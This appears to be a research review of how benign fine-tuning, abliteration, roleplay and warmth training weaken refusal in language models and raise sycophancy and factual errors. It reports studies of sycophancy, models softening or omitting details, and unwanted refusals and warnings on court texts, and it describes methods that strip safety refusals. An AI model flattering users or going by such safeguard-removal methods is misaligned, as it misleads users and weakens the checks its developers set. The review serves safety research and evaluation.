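Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why benign fine-tuning weakens refusal. The model may forget its safety training, as neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones. Or the new data may lead the model to favor helpfulness over harmlessness. Training on answered instructions rewards the model for deferring to the user, but not for following the developer's rules.

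A refusal rate can't show whether a model has stopped recognising harmful requests or still recognises them and answers anyway. *Minionese* (2026) summarises some earlier evidence from Zhao and colleagues (2025) that recognising and refusing are separate inside a model. They found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal slightly later. Some tricks that stopped a model from refusing left the harmfulness direction unchanged.

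Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that they trained on each parent model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to every fine-tuned version. This tests whether the information separating the two kinds of request is still where it was in the parent, whereas a probe retrained on each version could find it even if it had moved.

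They read the activations at the last token of the request, when the model has processed everything the user wrote. They also read them at the last of the prompt-template tokens that hand the turn to the assistant, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

At the end of the request, the frozen probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Their AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), never fell below 0.9987, even in the version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

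The change appears just before the answer. The AUROC is too coarse to show it well, because a probe can rank every pair correctly while the two groups move closer together. Cao and colleagues therefore measured the separation:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of scores within the groups

retention = separation in the fine-tune / separation in the parent

A retention of 1 means that nothing has changed. At the end of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13. Just before the answer, it fell to a median of 0.38 in versions with weakened refusal, against 0.87 in versions that had kept it. Both parts of the fraction contributed. Where refusal weakened, the gap between the averages shrank to about 0.53 of its original size while the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing one by the other gives 0.41, close to the reported median. (Medians don't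 divide exactly.)

Harmful requests moved toward the harmless side of the probe, while harmless requests did not move. At the cut-off that worked for the parent model, the frozen probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when read just before the answer, but at most 3% when read at the end of the request. Harmful and harmless requests were less separated in versions where harmful compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

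Individual requests show the same pattern. On a scale where the parent model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1, the bank robbery request was at 1.02 in the original Llama model just before the answer. It was at 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and at 1.01 after fine-tuning on maths problems. Across the versions with weakened refusal, the median position at that point was 0.39 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

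A request's position indicates how the model tends to respond, but doesn't determine whether it refuses. The position of a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, yet the model still declined it, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal.

### What a probe can't prove

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. As one of their controls, Cao and colleagues trained a second probe to tell long requests from short ones, and it also worked well, with an AUROC of about 0.9 in the parent models. Few people would conclude that these models use length to decide what to refuse. The models might not use the harmfulness signal at the end of the request either, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about it.

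The near-perfect scores also partly reflect the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which may differ in style as well as content. On requests from collections that the probes had never seen, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 even in the parent models. Retention at the end of these requests was also lower, with a median of 0.84 in versions with weakened refusal, but it was still well above the 0.46 measured just before the answer. These results support the summary that the model still recognises harm, but not the claim that it does so perfectly.

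The second signal, read just before the answer, may not measure harm. Cao and colleagues tested harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models often refuse by mistake. The parent's probe flagged 47% to 83% of them just before the answer, depending on the model, but only 1% to 6% at the end of the request. The later signal therefore looks more like an inclination to refuse than a judgement about the request. If so, it is not surprising that it fades when refusals do, because both measure nearly the same thing.

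Part of the fading probably also reflects information moving to where the old probe couldn't detect it. When Cao and colleagues trained new probes on each fine-tuned version, retention just before the answer rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

To test for causes, Guo and colleagues swapped activations between two versions of a Llama model. The first had received extra refusal training, and the second was the same model after 100 ordinary training examples had removed its refusals. They copied the first model's activations just before the answer into the second, one layer at a time, and measured how far refusal words led compliance words as the likely start of the answer. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original lead. The reverse swap turned the lead negative, meaning compliance words became more likely than refusal words.

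The swap at the final layer was almost certain to work, because the model computes its next word from that layer's output and very little else. Replacing the output is close to replacing the word. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative than that number, and they grew with depth. Cao and colleagues also found the change well before the final layer. In their models, versions that kept refusal and versions that lost it began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

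The ease with which refusal recovers is better evidence that the safety training survives in some form. Guo and colleagues found that ten examples of refusing harmful requests brought harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance in one version from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no further training. A model that could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones would need more help than that. However, a model that apologised in response to every request would also score 0%, and the knowledge tests that Guo and colleagues used to look for damage wouldn't reveal the problem.

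### Why refusal gives way so easily

Refusal seems to depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that standard safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Once an answer is under way, the model's predictions stay close to those of its base model, which would continue a bomb recipe. The model therefore goes on to refuse if its answer opens with "I can't", but gives the recipe if it opens with "1."

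This would explain why instruction data weakens refusal more than task data does. Alpaca's examples are requests to list, explain or write something, followed by answers that start at once. Harmful requests often take the same form, so a model that has learned to answer Alpaca's requests at once may answer harmful ones the same way. Maths problems don't resemble harmful requests, so the habit they teach is less likely to spread. This account is plausible, but Cao and colleagues leave open which features of the data weaken refusal.

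Some earlier researchers blamed the loss of refusal on a few unusual examples that happen to push the weights against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with the safety training. Harmful compliance in the Llama model still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for randomly chosen examples. This suggests that conflict weakens refusal further, but that fine-tuning weakens it even when there is little conflict.

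Guo and colleagues explain the weakening of refusal in terms of sensitivity, meaning how strongly a tiny change in the weights affects the probability of a refusal. After benign fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, while the same measure for answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that refusal runs through a narrow pathway near the output, which small updates easily disturb.

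The rise in sensitivity may partly be a result of weaker refusal rather than a cause of it. Suppose a model chooses between refusing, with probability p, and complying. The slope of log p with respect to the model's internal score for refusing is 1 − p, so it is 0.01 when the model refuses with 99% probability and 0.60 when that probability drops to 40%. A model that has begun to refuse less will therefore show much higher sensitivity on this measure, whatever caused the change. The model's answers to science questions stayed mostly correct, so this effect would have raised their sensitivity only a little. The effect doesn't explain why the rise is concentrated in the last layers, which is still some evidence for the pathway.

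*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a rival theory, in which early updates may avoid the parts of the model that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training loss then steers later updates toward them. The theory predicts that damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 25 of the 200 steps, out of an eventual 22. Under a fourth-power law, the rise by then would have been about one four-thousandth of the total. The comparison is imperfect because the theory describes a mathematical loss, not the share of requests a model complies with, and it may apply only to the first few steps. Still, in a typical run, most of the rise came early and compliance then levelled off.

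None of these accounts explains why school maths weakened refusal in OLMo-2-13B and in none of the other seven models.

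## What else changes when refusal is removed?

Makers of abliterated models often say the edit removes refusal and leaves everything else unchanged. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the research behind the method, gave this some support. It compared a small Llama model's answers to everyday requests before and after the edit. The answers were almost indistinguishable, and many were identical.

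However, one of those requests was for five foods native to Mexico, and a model can't be very bold or timid in answering that. A stricter test needs questions that the parent model never refuses but that still leave room for judgement.

### Betting on Warsaw stocks

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares how original and abliterated models bet on share prices on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which AI agents write briefs on a company and debate its prospects. A final agent, the research director, then bets on whether the share price will rise or fall over the next week. Fafuła saved the briefs and debates on 60 companies over 18 weeks in 2026 and had four models play the director: Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and an abliterated version of each. The same maker produced both abliterated versions.

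Each model made every bet five times, for 5,400 bets per model and 21,600 in total. Neither parent ever refused. Weekly price moves are nearly as unpredictable as coin flips, so a steady difference between a parent and its variant reflects inclination rather than skill.

Each bet included a confidence between 0 and 1, a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, and a "confession" (one sentence arguing against the model's own decision). The table shows how the abliterated models differed from their parent models.

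| Change from the parent | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions ("although", "despite") per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Choice of the one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

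Both abliterated models bet on a rise more often than the originals. The 95% interval for the increase is 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Fafuła calculated these intervals by resampling whole weeks, because share prices tend to move together.

The Warsaw index of large companies' 15.4% gain over the period can't explain the gap, because each parent and its variant received exactly the same material. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The optimism didn't improve investment results overall. The abliterated Gemma outperformed its parent in rising weeks and underperformed it in falling ones, as would be expected from betting on a rise more often.

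The evidence on words of doubt is less clear. Both abliterated models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain", but they made more concessions. If concessions count as doubt, Gemma's total went up and only Qwen's went down. Longer confessions also lower the proportion of doubt words without removing any. If the Gemma parent's confessions averaged about 12 words, adding four neutral words to each would account for the whole drop. In Qwen, the same explanation would require confessions of about four words, which is hardly enough for a sentence of self-criticism. The drop in Qwen is therefore probably real, but longer confessions may explain part of the drop in Gemma.

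### Did the edit release something?

Some of these changes could be disinhibition, meaning that safety training holds back a bolder character that was already there and removing refusal lets it out. More optimism and fewer words of doubt fit this account, but a disinhibited model should also state more confidence, and only Qwen did. Gemma's average confidence barely moved, but the share of its bets with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16% to 30%. Disinhibition alone does not easily explain why one model would become surer of itself and the other less sure.

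Fafuła also argues that there was nothing to release, because the parent models never refused the task. This is weaker evidence against disinhibition than the reversal in confidence, because safety training may teach a model to hedge about money without refusing to discuss it, and an edit aimed at refusal could remove the hedging too. But the reversal comes from only two model families, and it doesn't rule out a narrower form of disinhibition that affects the bets and the wording but not the stated confidence.

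Fafuła favors the explanation that the edit also disturbs other parts of the model's decision-making, with effects that depend on how each model is built. This is plausible because Joad and colleagues found that the direction people usually suppress tracks whether content is harmful or harmless more than it tracks refusal in general. Suppressing it could therefore affect how a model weighs risk.

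General incompetence is a less likely cause. All four models returned every decision in the required format, and the abliterated Qwen followed the instructions as well as its parent did. But the abliterated Gemma named a concrete event that would change its mind in 85% of bets, compared with 95% for its parent.

But the study has no control edit of the same size that is unrelated to refusal, so any comparable disturbance might have made the models just as optimistic. The optimism might also be a form of agreement. If the briefs and debates leaned toward buying, a model more inclined to agree with them would bet on a rise more often. Fafuła acknowledges that the shift may be a general positivity or agreeableness, and that only a test outside finance could settle this. The models also made all their bets in Polish and in a single assigned role.

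The abliterated Gemma's stated confidence was lower, but its bets were no less consistent. In all four models, repeated bets on the same stock and week agreed more than 90% of the time. Stated confidence could therefore mislead users about how consistently a model will act.

### A failed prediction and two technical errors

Fafuła preregistered three predictions before collecting the data, so that he couldn't later pick whichever results looked best. Only the prediction of greater optimism clearly passed.

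The second prediction was that abliterated models would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower. Hardly any bets from any model fell in that range, and none from either version of Gemma did. Qwen's rate moved in the predicted direction, but by only 0.15 points, and Fafuła counts the prediction as not confirmed. With a cut-off of 0.60, which he chose after seeing the data, Gemma's rate moved in the opposite direction from the prediction.

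The third prediction was about words of doubt. Fafuła had promised to finalize the list of words before the run but did so only afterwards, so he treats that result as exploratory.

When Fafuła compared uncompressed models, the abliterated Gemma stated low confidence more often than its parent. In an earlier pilot, the abliterated model's low-confidence answers had disappeared, which he called an "excision of doubt", but the parent and the variant in that pilot had been compressed with different software. The pilot's models also gave contradictory answers in 45% of cases over five attempts, compared with 5% to 9% in the final study.

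The other error arose in the main study. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which put brackets around its instructions and replaced the line breaks with symbols. Fafuła noticed because the number of tokens the model received didn't match the parent's. He threw out the whole run for that model and repeated it with the parent's template.

He concludes that such errors are the rule in studies of community models, but two errors in one research project are not much evidence for that. They are still worrying because both produced results that looked publishable, and a researcher who checked only the answers would probably have missed them.

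### Abliterated models score lower on truthfulness

The best-replicated side effect involves a test of common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because they believe a myth, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In the multiple-choice version, a computer reads off the probability that the model gives to each of several true and false answers. Then

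score = probability of the true answers / probability of all the listed answers

Abliteration lowered this score by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 chat models tested in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Within each of the five model families, the larger models lost less. In the Qwen family, for example, the smallest model lost 4.6 points and the largest lost 1.4. Scores on a general-knowledge exam hardly changed.

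Two tests from June 2026 found larger losses. One covered an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. It scored 51.39% on TruthfulQA, compared with 58.25% for its parent, and 83.78% on general knowledge, compared with 84.44%. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the other test, of a Llama model the team abliterated for use at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court.

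| Parent model | Change in general knowledge | Change in TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 13 older chat models (average) | −0.5 points | −3.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.7 points | −7.1 points |

The newer models are fairly large, so size doesn't reliably protect a model from this loss. Careful editing doesn't reliably prevent it either. Wuhrmann and colleagues used an edit designed to disturb other behaviour as little as possible, and their model lost just as much as the Qwen variant, which its maker calls a crude proof of concept.

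A model's score can fall without any myth becoming more probable than the true answer. Suppose the question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the only listed answers are that it breaks and that you get seven years of bad luck. If a model gives these answers probabilities of 4% and 2%, it scores 67%. If an edit raises the second probability to 3%, the score falls to 57%, although the true answer is still more probable.

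In the Qwen3.5-27B test, though, the preferred answer often changed too. In a stricter version of the test, a model passes a question only if it gives the correct answer its highest probability. The parent passed 329 of the 817 questions, and the abliterated version passed 282.

### Why might the score fall?

Abliteration may make models more agreeable. Some TruthfulQA questions take a myth for granted, such as one asking why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. An unmodified Llama model rejected the premise. The abliterated version answered that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons for a cover-up, including national security and the fear of panic. This looks like deference to a user who seems to believe in the cover-up.

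But many of the questions contain no hint of what the user believes. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) also gives little reason to expect refusal and agreement to move together, because making a model more or less sycophantic had little consistent effect on whether it refused harmful requests. That experiment changed sycophancy and measured refusal, though, so removing refusal could still affect sycophancy.

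Another possibility is that abliterated models are more likely to assert popular errors, whatever the user thinks. TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that chat models learn to refuse. Safety training may have made the parent models less likely to make such claims, and the edit may have partly reversed that. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) offers a related explanation. It reports that refusal and hallucination are entangled inside models, and that suppressing information related to refusal makes them less truthful.

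Removing refusal can lower a model's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA without changing the information the model holds. When models write their own answers, Lin and colleagues count "No comment" and "I don't know" as true, so a model that answered every question with "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They measure informativeness separately for this reason. If the original model declines to discuss a conspiracy theory and the modified version tries to answer but makes a mistake, only the modified version loses a point.

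The third possibility is that the fall is an artifact of the multiple-choice format. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be worded differently from false ones. For instance, the correct answer on whether juice fasts detoxify the body begins with a statement that there is no scientific evidence. An edit that makes a model less likely to choose such cautious phrases would lower its score even if its knowledge was unchanged.

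A serious weakness of TruthfulQA is that a simple decision tree that never sees the questions could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version (*Truth Neurons*, 2025). *DISCO* (2025) notes that the benchmark's creators now recommend a version with one true and one false answer. However, in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could still separate correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers fairly well using just six surface features. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, so models may have memorised some of the answers. An edit might therefore disturb a model's memory of those answers without changing its tendency to tell the truth.

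Scores also fell when models wrote their own answers, so the format can't easily explain the whole drop. In Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, the hobbyist's comparison of published versions of one Google model, these scores fell in all 23 variants. That includes the variants that were not abliterations, so part of the fall may come simply from altering the model.

On balance, the evidence suggests that abliteration changes how models handle dubious claims, though the size of the change is uncertain. These scores do not show that the models have become more agreeable.

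### How to tell the explanations apart

A researcher could ask about each myth in two ways, once neutrally and once with the user stating that the myth is true. A more agreeable model would make extra mistakes mainly when the user endorses the myth. A model that was simply readier to assert popular errors would make them either way. The quantity to calculate is

extra agreement = (variant's errors with endorsement − variant's neutral errors) − (parent's errors with endorsement − parent's neutral errors)

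Suppose the parent gets 20% of neutral questions wrong and 30% when the user endorses the myth, while the abliterated model gets 26% and 36% wrong. The abliterated model is less accurate in both cases, but endorsement raises each model's error rate by 10 points, so the abliterated model shows no extra agreement. If it got 20% and 40% wrong instead, its extra agreement would be 10 points. A third version of each question, in which the user doubts the myth, would be a useful check because an agreeable model should do better there.

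Sorting free-written answers into true, false and declined would show whether the variant makes more false claims or only declines less often. To check whether wording caused the fall, researchers could use Namjoo and colleagues' cleaned version of TruthfulQA, where the correct answer is much harder to identify from surface features. If the fall disappears there, wording was probably the cause.

A breakdown by topic would take even less work, since TruthfulQA already sorts its questions into 38 categories. If the edit removes caution about sensitive claims, the losses should be mostly in categories like conspiracies and stereotypes. If they are just as large for questions about proverbs, a more general explanation is likely.

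### Fewer omissions in court documents

Removing refusal can also make a model more faithful to the text it is given. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. The court's criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, and some models refuse to process them or add warnings that the staff don't want.

Wuhrmann and colleagues built 5,200 test prompts from 100 passages in public rulings. Abliteration cut the Llama model's refusals from 6.8% to zero but its added warnings only from 7.9% to 5.1%, so the tendency to add warnings seems partly separate from refusal. Translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

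The abliterated model's summaries seem more complete than its parent's. A language model acting as a judge flagged 3.7% of them for omitting or softening sensitive details, compared with 12.3% of the parent's. Different judges agreed only moderately on this measure, and a summary's length also affects how much it omits. But Wuhrmann and colleagues read some of the summaries and found that the parent sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the abliterated model kept. Counting refusals would miss these omissions, because the parent appeared to have done what the user asked.

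An IT specialist at the court also noticed that the abliterated model was wordier. This was an informal impression, but it matches the longer confessions in Fafuła's study.

The court wanted help with legal documents, but the edit also raised the model's compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%. In a smaller test, a short system prompt telling the model that it worked for the court roughly halved refusals without changing the weights, so an institution with a similar problem may have a milder option.

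### Toxicity in older variants

Research on toxic language shows that the side effects of a particular community fine-tune are hard to predict. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave small chat models and their popular variants 2,400 prompts, many of them highly toxic. A classifier judged whether each reply was abusive toward a group. An uncensored version of Llama-2-7B gave toxic replies to 10.0% of the prompts, compared with 6.3% for the chat model. An abliterated version of Gemma-2-2B did so for 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for its parent, a difference of about five replies.

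Removing refusal was not the only difference between these models. The uncensored Llama's toxicity rate was close to the base model's 9.2%, so its maker may have lost or bypassed much of the chat model's post-training. Training on data unrelated to refusal could have an even larger effect. When Hawkins and colleagues trained the older Gemma-2B chat model on the Dolly collection of ordinary instructions, its toxicity rate rose from 1.1% to 8.8%.

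Edits of the same parent model also differ widely in how much damage they do. In the Abliterlitics comparison, their school maths scores ranged from about two points above the parent's to about 21 points below it.

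## What do roleplay and warmth training do to refusal and agreement?

Makers of roleplay fine-tunes want a model that stays in character. A murderer in a mystery shouldn't break off to recommend a helpline, and a tyrant shouldn't turn supportive by the third message. Makers therefore train on fiction and character dialogue, where people threaten, sulk and lie when the plot requires it. Warmth training aims to make an assistant sound like a caring friend. Both kinds of training are meant to change a model's manner, so any drop in refusals is a side effect.

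### Ninety-five characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured this side effect in 95 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, each of which they trained to play one character. The training examples come from RoleBench, a public dataset in which characters answer general instructions and questions about their own lives. The accompanying prompt goes against a chat assistant's habits by telling the model to imitate the character's way of speaking, hide that it is an AI and avoid being too formal or polite.

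Training raised the average role-playing score from 19.62 to 27.32. The score measures how closely a model's wording matches reference answers, and a perfect match scores 100. Describing the character in the system prompt without training raised the score to only 21.49, which helps explain why makers train their models.

The average refusal rate on 520 harmful instructions fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. GPT-4o judged whether each answer explicitly rejected the request, so the rate doesn't measure how many of the other answers gave any help. For example, a villain character's answer to a question about explosives could be just an evil laugh, which wouldn't count as a refusal even though it explains nothing.

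Much of the average loss may come from instruction tuning in general rather than from roleplay. RoleBench's general instructions look much like the ordinary instruction data that raised harmful compliance in all of Cao and colleagues' runs. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a control on the same instructions with plain answers, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point fall came from the roleplay.

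The differences between characters are more informative, because the training was otherwise the same. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9%, and the model of Queen Catherine, a wise and compassionate ruler, refused 94.0%. The gap between Krueger and Queen Catherine is about 70 percentage points, compared with at most about 26 between Cao and colleagues' random seeds.

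These four belong to a group of ten characters that Zhao and colleagues studied more closely. Without Krueger and Gaston, the other eight models still refused about 12 points less often than the original, on average. This holds whichever of the study's three sets of harmful requests the figures come from.

### Is villainy the problem?

Zhao and colleagues think that immersion in the role overrides the safeguards, and that the model uses the character's voice to justify the harmful act. Refusing conflicts with playing Gaston well, because he brags and bullies, but it is in character for Hawking, who explains things calmly and would hardly help anyone build a bomb.

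But Hawking also talks more like a chat assistant than Gaston does. Models might refuse more when they play characters whose speech is closer to the assistant's usual manner, whatever the characters' morals. Po, the panda in the paper's title, is the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, yet in the paper's opening example a model playing him justifies a harmful act in his playful tone. That doesn't fit the villain theory well, though it's only one example.

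Zhao and colleagues' remedy offers a partial test. It first looks for training replies that might weaken refusal, by comparing how probable the original model finds each reply under different system prompts:

role score = log (probability with the role prompt / probability with no prompt)

unsafe score = log (probability with the role prompt and unsafe instructions / probability with no prompt)

The method flags a reply if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Both fractions have the same denominator, so this simply means that adding the unsafe instructions makes the reply more probable. The method flagged about 40% of the replies for Krueger and 20% for Hawking. The model then trains on everything, but with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions on the flagged replies:

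loss = ordinary training loss + λ × drift on the flagged replies

λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table shows average refusal rates for the ten characters across the three sets of harmful requests.

| Parent model | Original | After roleplay training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

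The remedy restored 56% to 82% of the lost refusals and left the role-playing scores almost unchanged. A model can therefore learn to play a character while losing far fewer refusals than it does in ordinary roleplay training.

The choice of replies mattered less. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen replies, the Llama model refused 82.9% of harmful requests, a gain about 70% as large as the full improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping part of the training close to the original model. This fits the idea that distance from the assistant's usual manner weakens refusal, although choosing the flagged replies added another four points. Training one model as a kind pirate and another as a soft-spoken poisoner would help separate the two explanations.

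After roleplay training, the Llama model resisted far fewer requests disguised to get past its safeguards (46.1%, down from 78.8%), but the Qwen and Gemma models resisted slightly more. Zhao and colleagues note that these gains came mainly on requests hidden in ciphers or computer code, which the retrained models were probably worse at reading and so less able to answer.

### Reminders that the model is an AI

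The RoleBench prompt tells a model to hide that it is an AI. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three small chat models on 26,346 questions about Singapore, with answers written by GPT-4. About 15% of these answers instead disclose that an AI wrote them, with phrases such as "as a language model", because GPT-4 couldn't look up current events.

Li and colleagues rewrote the answers as plain prose, then made two versions without the reminders, one of which told the model it was a tourist guide in Singapore. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to 5,000 harmful questions, as judged by a separate model.

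| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| With reminders | 3.1% | 24.0% | 4.3% |
| Without reminders | 39.3% | 38.0% | 5.8% |
| Without reminders, as a tourist guide | 64.2% | 32.8% | 6.4% |

Removing the reminders raised the Llama model's rate by 36 points and Mistral's by 14, but hardly affected Qwen's. Li and colleagues conclude that the reminders strengthen the model's identity as a language model, which preserves the safety training that came with it.

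A simpler explanation is that removing the reminders also removed examples of refusal. The reminders usually came with an apology for being unable to give the latest events, followed by a description of the usual ones. The training data therefore lost up to 4,000 examples of a model politely declining part of a question. That loss could explain the result by itself, especially since Guo and colleagues needed only ten refusals to restore refusal in a Llama model. Deleting only the apologies, or only the words "language model", would show which of them matters.

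The evidence that roles harm refusal is weaker. Li and colleagues varied the role in two datasets, which allows 15 comparisons between training with and without one. Training with a role raised the rate of unsafe answers in 11 of them. But apart from Llama's increase from 39.3% to 64.2%, no change was larger than about five points, and some were improvements. The other role was a medical professional, which is also very different from a villain like Freddy Krueger.

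Formatting had a clearer effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote a set of medical answers in the itemised style that chat assistants favour, the Llama model trained on them gave unsafe answers 4.5% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the original wording. The other two models also improved. Li and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the text resembles what the model would have written. Character dialogue is very different from a bulleted list, so this also supports the idea that distance from the model's own style matters. That distance can't explain Llama's jump, though, because the line about the tourist guide left the answers unchanged. Li and colleagues call the effect of roles "still mysterious for now".

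### Warmer replies, more mistakes

The studies of roleplay training above measured refusal, but a model playing a character may also agree with the user too readily. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with personas that varied in agreeableness. In nine of them, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The other four showed no such link, including one tiny model that agreed every time. Roleplay therefore has no single effect on agreement, since a model playing a doting friend will treat the same user differently from one playing a hostile interrogator.

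Warmth training, in contrast, keeps the model an AI assistant and changes only how it talks, making every reply sound more like a doting friend. The main evidence is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026). They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the result: two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and GPT-4o itself.

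The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35% depending on the task. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't describe these averages.)

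The gap between the warm and original models also varied with the feelings the user expressed. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

The researchers tested agreement by adding a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was already about 7 points higher when the user suggested nothing, so only about 4 of the 11 points are extra agreement with the user. Some of those 4 may reflect lower confidence rather than more deference.

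The warm models refused about as many harmful requests as the originals. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can become more agreeable without refusing less, because Ibrahim and colleagues designed the training data to preserve refusal. They sampled equally from six types of conversation, one of which was refusals. Few makers of companion models are likely to take this precaution.

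### Was warmth the cause?

General damage to the models doesn't explain the errors. Scores on general knowledge and school maths held up, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length lowers the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

As a better control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. (In the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the control covered only two.) These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

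Ibrahim and colleagues say that this rules out the training process and the data as causes. It doesn't quite, because they had no model trained on the conversations as they were. The change they measured has two parts:

warm model − parent = effect of the unrewritten conversations + effect of the warm rewriting

Suppose that training on the unrewritten conversations raises errors by 4 points, that warm rewriting adds 3 and that cold rewriting removes 4. The warm model would then be 7 points worse than its parent, and the cold model would be no worse. That is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues found, yet more than half of the warm model's increase in errors would have come from training on the conversations rather than from the warm rewriting.

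*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) did use controls trained on the same data. It attributes much of the decline after training on the ShareGPT collection, which Ibrahim and colleagues also used, to distribution shift. The training text differed from the model's earlier training data, whether or not the text had been made warmer.

Warmth still seems to cause some of the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three models the warmth instructions in a system prompt and found a similar but smaller and less consistent rise in errors. When the user stated a wrong belief, the rise reached 14 points in the Qwen model and 12 in the larger Llama model. Distribution shift can't have caused this rise, because the test involved no training. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* also reports that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy weakened factual recall and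 honesty.

The warmth prompt in those tests, though, told the model to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, to reassure them and to validate their feelings. *FIGS* tried a prompt that asked for warmth in proportion to the situation and told the model to hold its position under pressure. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 8.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64.4% to 24.9%. Neither model became worse at acknowledging users' feelings, so a model can be warm and still disagree, at least when told to do both. A neutral, factual prompt reduced sycophancy further, by 5 to 18 points across four models, but those models then failed to respond properly to users' feelings in 8% to 42% of cases.

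### Warm replies to disagreeable users

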